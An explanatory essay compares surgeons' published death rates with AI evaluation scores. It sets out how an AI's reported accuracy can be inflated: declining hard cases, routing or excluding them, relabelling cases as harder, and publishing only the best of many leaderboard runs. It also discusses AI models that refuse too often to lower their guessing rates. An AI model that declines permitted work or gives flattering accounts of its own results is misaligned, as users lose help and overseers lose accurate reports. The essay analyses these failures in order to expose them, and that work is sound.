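Reviewers still disagree about how to weigh this evidence. Shahian and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the evidence of avoidance was compelling for angioplasty but not for heart surgery. In August 2026 Leivaditis and colleagues called risk aversion the "most consistently documented unintended consequence" of publication, but also credited it with modest but meaningful improvements in patients' outcomes. They did not formally assess the quality of the studies, and their main example of improvement is the 41% fall in New York's adjusted death rate, about half of which reflects a rise in expected deaths. Shahian and colleagues' distinction between the two treatments is therefore the safer guide.

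### Taking the hardest cases out of the score

If doctors avoid patients because a death would damage their score, one remedy is to stop counting those patients. Some health authorities have done this for heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. These patients are the most likely to die after an angioplasty, but reopening the artery quickly gives them their best chance of survival. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors became less risk-averse after these patients were excluded, although some other high-risk patients may still go without treatment.

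Excluding patients in shock means someone has to decide who counts as being in shock. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 angioplasties, ten of them on patients in shock. Four of those ten die, and so do six of the other 990. Excluding the shock patients lowers the hospital's death rate from 1.0% to 0.6%. If staff then reclassify two of the six deaths as shock cases, the rate drops to 0.4%. Definitions of shock already vary a great deal. In one comparison, 2.56% of angioplasty patients in Michigan were in shock and only 0.38% in New York, partly because New York's definition was stricter.

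Excluding patients also means the public score no longer measures how well a hospital treats them. A hospital could keep a confidential record of those cases and have outside doctors review the deaths, which would preserve the information without publishing it.

Reporting by hospital instead of by surgeon reduces the weight of a single death without leaving anyone out. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, the American professional body, rates whole programmes this way. Ganeshan and Baburi surveyed British trainees and found that 89% supported publishing death rates by hospital and 23% by surgeon. However, a hospital can still turn patients away, and a weak surgeon can be hard to spot in a good team.

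Dranove and colleagues suggest scoring hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness, not only those who have an operation. A hospital that refused to operate on a heart attack patient who then died would still have to count the death. California and Wisconsin already reported deaths by illness, and the researchers found no consistent sign that doctors there had shifted surgery towards healthier patients. Readmissions for heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points relative to other states without clinical report cards. But California's reports began to take effect only in the last year of the study, and both states used cruder data than New York, so doctors may have given the reports less attention.

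## How an AI's score can be raised by choosing its cases

Surgeons could improve their published death rates by turning patients away or by recording more illness. People who build or deploy an AI can similarly raise its score without making it more skilful. They can have it decline hard cases, send those cases to another system, leave them out of the count, label its cases as harder than they are, or publish only its best results.

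### Declining hard cases

Suppose the clinic's AI receives all 1,000 cases in a month, and its developer then sets it to decline the 200 hard ones.

| | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every case | 100% | 932 | 68 | 0 | 93.2% |
| Declines hard cases | 80% | 792 | 8 | 200 | 99.0% |

The change prevents 60 mistakes and loses 140 right answers. It may still be sensible if the clinic's doctors can handle the hard cases well, but a buyer who saw only the last column would think the AI had improved.

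Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish two error rates for a system that can decline cases. *Selective risk* is errors divided by answered cases, here 8/800, or 1%. *Generalised risk* is the same errors divided by all cases, here 8/1,000, or 0.8%. Selective risk is the right figure for a patient whose case the AI has answered, but it is a poor guide to the whole system because it ignores the declined cases. Generalised risk is zero for a system that never answers, so it also means little without the coverage.

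Traub and colleagues therefore average generalised risk over every possible confidence threshold, so that a developer can't improve the score by picking a convenient one. Researchers more often average selective risk, which gives great weight to confident mistakes. Suppose an AI ranks 100 cases from most to least confident. A mistake on the first case counts about seven times as much as a mistake on the 50th in an average of selective risk, but only about twice as much in an average of generalised risk. The choice between the two averages substantially changed the rankings of 13 confidence measures on five of the six datasets that Traub and colleagues tested.

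### Guessing on a knowledge test

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes results that show how much models differ in their willingness to decline. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 difficult factual questions. Models may not look anything up, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. If *c* is the number of right answers, *i* the number of wrong ones and *N* the number of questions, the main score is

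100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model guessed wrongly out of those it did not get right. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues put this rate at 26% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, 64% for xAI's Grok 4 and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5. A later results page from Artificial Analysis gives 17% for Grok 4.20, the lowest listed, while GPT-5.5 was the most accurate.

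A low rate does not make a model the best choice, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. Another version of Artificial Analysis's results page lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Case mix also affects the rates, because each one covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A model that knows more is left with a smaller and probably harder set.

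In the 2025 results, the rankings change with the measure. The figures below are per 100 questions and are calculated from the scores Jackson and colleagues report. They also include an imaginary model that never answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 |
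| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

GPT-5 has the highest accuracy, and the silent model has the lowest hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the silent model would also have come fourth out of 36 on the main score. It is a useful baseline, like copying the market price on ForecastBench.

The main score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-5 gives 23 more right answers than Haiku and about 28 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 83% of the good from a right one. That may be true for a researcher who checks every answer, but not for a nurse looking up a dose.

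Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. A test that rewarded only a low guessing rate would encourage them to build models that decline too often. The firm's broader index of AI ability now counts both accuracy and guessing. According to Raschka, who tracks the index, accuracy on this test contributes 10% of the total, and the share of failed questions on which the model made no wrong guess contributes 5%. A model that declined every question would earn 5 of those 15 points, the same as a model that answered everything and got half right. A model that got half right and declined the rest would earn 10.

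Models may decline for many reasons, and these results are not evidence that any developer trained a model to decline to raise its score.

### Sending hard cases to another system

A company that runs two AIs could raise the accuracy of both by moving cases between them. This example is hypothetical.

Suppose a company gives a cheap model 800 easy cases and 100 of medium difficulty, and the model is right on 98% of the easy ones and 80% of the medium ones. An expensive model handles 100 hard cases and is right on 60%. The company then sends the medium cases to the expensive model, which is also right on 80% of them. The cheap model's accuracy rises from 96% to 98%, and the expensive model's from 60% to 70%, but customers get as many right answers as before, 924 out of 1,000.

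This happens because the medium cases were the hardest the cheap model handled but are the easiest the expensive one receives. Cancer doctors call the same effect *stage migration*. When better scans move some patients from an early stage to a late one, survival can improve in both stages even if nobody lives longer. Publishing the two models' combined accuracy would show that nothing had changed, but it would not help if the company sent the hard cases to people and counted only the AIs' answers.

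### Leaving cases out of the count

Customer-service companies often judge an AI by its *resolution rate*. Fin's *AI CS Part 1*, a post from a company that sells such an AI, defines this as the percentage resolved out of "the questions the AI Agent is involved in". The rate excludes questions that go straight to people.

Suppose a shop has 10,000 conversations a month. Its AI takes part in 6,000 and resolves 4,320, so its resolution rate is 72%, although it resolves only 43% of all conversations. The shop then stops giving the AI the 1,000 refund disputes, of which it had resolved 200. The rate rises to 82%, but the staff have 200 more conversations to finish.

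Fin says that its points about the rate apply to comparisons between AIs "given the same setup", and adds in a footnote that once a company has chosen an AI, the real goal is total resolutions. Both points are sensible. But in the same post, Fin estimates costs by multiplying a rate of 72% by a company's whole conversation volume, which is correct only if the AI takes part in every conversation. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a quoted rate is a share of all conversations or only of those the AI took part in.

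Leaving out tasks that fail to run could raise an AI system's score on a coding test. Suppose a system solves 275 of 500 tasks, and another 25 fail to run on the developer's computers. Its score is 55% if the developer counts those 25 as failures and 58% if the developer leaves them out. Leaving them out may be fair if the computers are at fault, but tasks that need unusual software may also be harder than the rest. The developer could publish both scores with little extra work.

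### Making cases look harder

Adjusted scores depend on a record of how hard each case was, and AI now helps write many of those records. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, and coding tools search the notes for diagnoses to bill. American insurers often pay more for patients with more recorded illness, so providers have a financial reason to want fuller records. DeepScribe's *HCC Code Capture Intelligence for Value-Based Care*, a sales page for one such tool, advertises improved "Risk Adjustment Factor" scores, which measure how ill patients appear.

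In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed Blue Cross and Blue Shield claims for anaemia after childbirth, which is usually caused by heavy bleeding. They separated hospitals where this diagnosis had grown by more than 30% from the rest.

| | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusions, spring 2022 | Transfusions, early 2025 |
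|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Recorded anaemia tripled at the first group of hospitals, while transfusions, a common treatment for it, rose by half from a very low level. Some of the increase in recorded anaemia may correct earlier under-recording. Those hospitals started at half the others' rate, so catching up would account for about 4 points of the 8-point increase. Milder anaemia also doesn't need a transfusion, so recording it more fully wouldn't change the transfusion rate.

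An audit at one hospital system is harder to explain this way. The diagnosis had risen there from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions, and fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 5% of the system's maternity patients had the condition. But the auditor was an insurer, and it had chosen one of the most extreme systems in the country.

The insurers' association has since estimated that hospitals' AI coding tools cost $942 million over two years. Its vice president of clinical affairs, Razia Hashmi, accepted that there "may be an element of correct coding" (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). The companies that make the tools reply that they are correcting years of incomplete records (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). In its *Fact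 Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population, though ageing can't explain much of a threefold rise among women giving birth.

It is also uncertain how much of the increase AI caused. Wennberg and colleagues show that it coincided with the spread of AI tools, but they also cite a federal finding that recorded severity was rising in Medicare between 2014 and 2019, before most hospitals had such tools. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, made a more direct comparison between 698 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted a scribe and 867 who did not. Adopters' billing rose by the equivalent of about $3,000 a year per doctor, and insurers did not reject more of their claims. The study did not establish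 whether the doctors had provided more care, recorded it more accurately or exaggerated it.

Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a Texas cancer practice where diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with AI scribes. They think such increases often come from details that busy doctors used to leave out.

Even honest improvements in record-keeping make adjusted scores harder to compare if only some organisations adopt them. In an earlier example, the second clinic's AI made 31 errors where the doctors would have made 34, a ratio of 0.91. If a new scribe led staff to label 20 of the clinic's 100 routine cases as hard, the doctors' expected errors would rise to 41.6 and the ratio would fall to 0.75, the same as the better AI's. The ratio would fall by the same amount whether the scribe had invented complications or noted real ones that other clinics ignore. The evidence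 so far concerns payments to hospitals, so this effect on an AI's score is only a possibility. It would be most likely where the same company supplies both the AI adviser and the scribe.

### Publishing the best of many results

Selective publication has occurred on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model there and published only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

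A score based on a limited number of votes includes some luck, and the highest of several scores usually includes good luck. The researchers showed this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies that luck typically moves a score by about 11. With that much luck, the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead over an equally good model wrongly implies winning about 53% of votes against it.

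LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' margins of error overlap. They do, so the gap is probably luck, which is why publishing only the higher score would mislead people.

LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report two simulated gains, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that the simulated spread between versions was arbitrary, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That estimate is plausible if the gain comes only from luck, because luck affects scores less as votes increase. The researchers could not see the private scores, so how much Meta gained is unknown.

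Some of the gain from testing many versions is also real. If the versions differ, the winner may be a better model, at least in the opinion of the Arena's voters, and LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find it. New votes after release remove only the part of the score that came from luck. LMArena said it would mark scores as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

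The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues say that only a few developers seemed to know they could test several versions this way, while LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on it.

### How far the comparison with surgeons holds

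A surgeon might refuse a case out of fear for their reputation. An AI has no such fear, but training can have a similar effect if developers penalise wrong answers much more heavily than refusals. Developers do have a stake in the scores, since Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being evaluated based on the Arena's scores.

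One error hardly affects the accuracy of an AI that answers a million questions, so its developer has less reason to worry about individual cases than a surgeon whose score can be spoiled by one death. The developer or the office using the AI would gain more by excluding a whole category of hard cases, such as refund disputes. That can be done with one change to a routing rule, while turning away a whole category of patients would take separate decisions by hundreds of surgeons.

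Such a change should also be easier to expose in an AI than in a surgeon, because an evaluator can give the AI the cases it declined or never received. Nobody can find out how a surgeon would have done with a patient who went elsewhere. To run this test, the evaluator needs the stored cases, the right answers and the same version of the AI, which its developer may already have replaced.

Selective reporting is also easy because an AI can be rerun on the same case. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of hard cases and its errors on repeated attempts are independent. At least one of three attempts will then be right on 97% of those cases. A developer who counted only the best attempt could report 97%, but a user who asks once will get the right answer only 70% of the time.

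### What the safeguards would cost and miss

Reporting coverage alongside accuracy is the easiest safeguard where an organisation already logs every case. It would reveal that an AI had begun to decline a fifth of its cases, but not that it had replaced hard cases with easy ones. If the clinic's AI answered 400 routine cases and 100 hard ones, its accuracy would be 93.2%. If it answered 500 routine cases instead, its accuracy would be 99%. Coverage is 50% both times, so the clinic would have to report it separately for routine and hard cases to show the difference. Chatbot companies usually can't calculate even their overall coverage.

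If someone else recorded each case's difficulty before the AI saw it, staff could not relabel cases afterwards. At two minutes a case, rating the clinic's whole caseload would take about 33 hours a month, and rating a random 200 about seven. The ratings would have to stay hidden from whoever decides where cases go, or that person could use them to send the AI the easy ones. The ratings would not stop a developer from testing 27 versions and publishing one result.

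Fixed rules for exclusions are easy to write, but they will sometimes be unfair, for example when a power cut counts as a failure by the AI. Publishing the score both with and without the excluded cases reduces this unfairness. The rules would miss any case that someone diverted before it was counted. Staff could also relabel a failure so that it qualified for exclusion, as hospitals could with patients in shock. A company that writes its own rules can exclude the cases its AI handles badly.

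To limit selective publication, Singh and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish every score permanently and let each developer test no more than about three private versions at once. Developers would have to reveal their failures, and some would test less. If luck affected scores as much as it did in the researchers' experiment, the best of three identical copies would still score about 9 points too high, but readers could see the other two scores. The rule would not cover tests that developers run on their own computers, so they could still choose which of those results to announce.

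An outside audit can check more than any other safeguard, because the auditor can draw a random sample from all the cases that arose, rerun the AI on them and compare the labels with the original records. It is also the most burdensome, because it takes specialists' time and gives outsiders access to private records. Some of those records may no longer exist. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) warns that some AI scribes may not keep recordings or transcripts, which limits independent checks.

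Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio of a visit with the signed note. These audits would catch a diagnosis that nobody had discussed, but they would not correct the advantage of a clinic whose scribe accurately records every minor illness, because each of its notes would pass. The auditor would have to relabel cases from several clinics blind to find that advantage, as with the insurer's two offices. An auditor who sees only the released version of an AI would also miss the private versions that scored worse, unless the developer had to register each test before running it.
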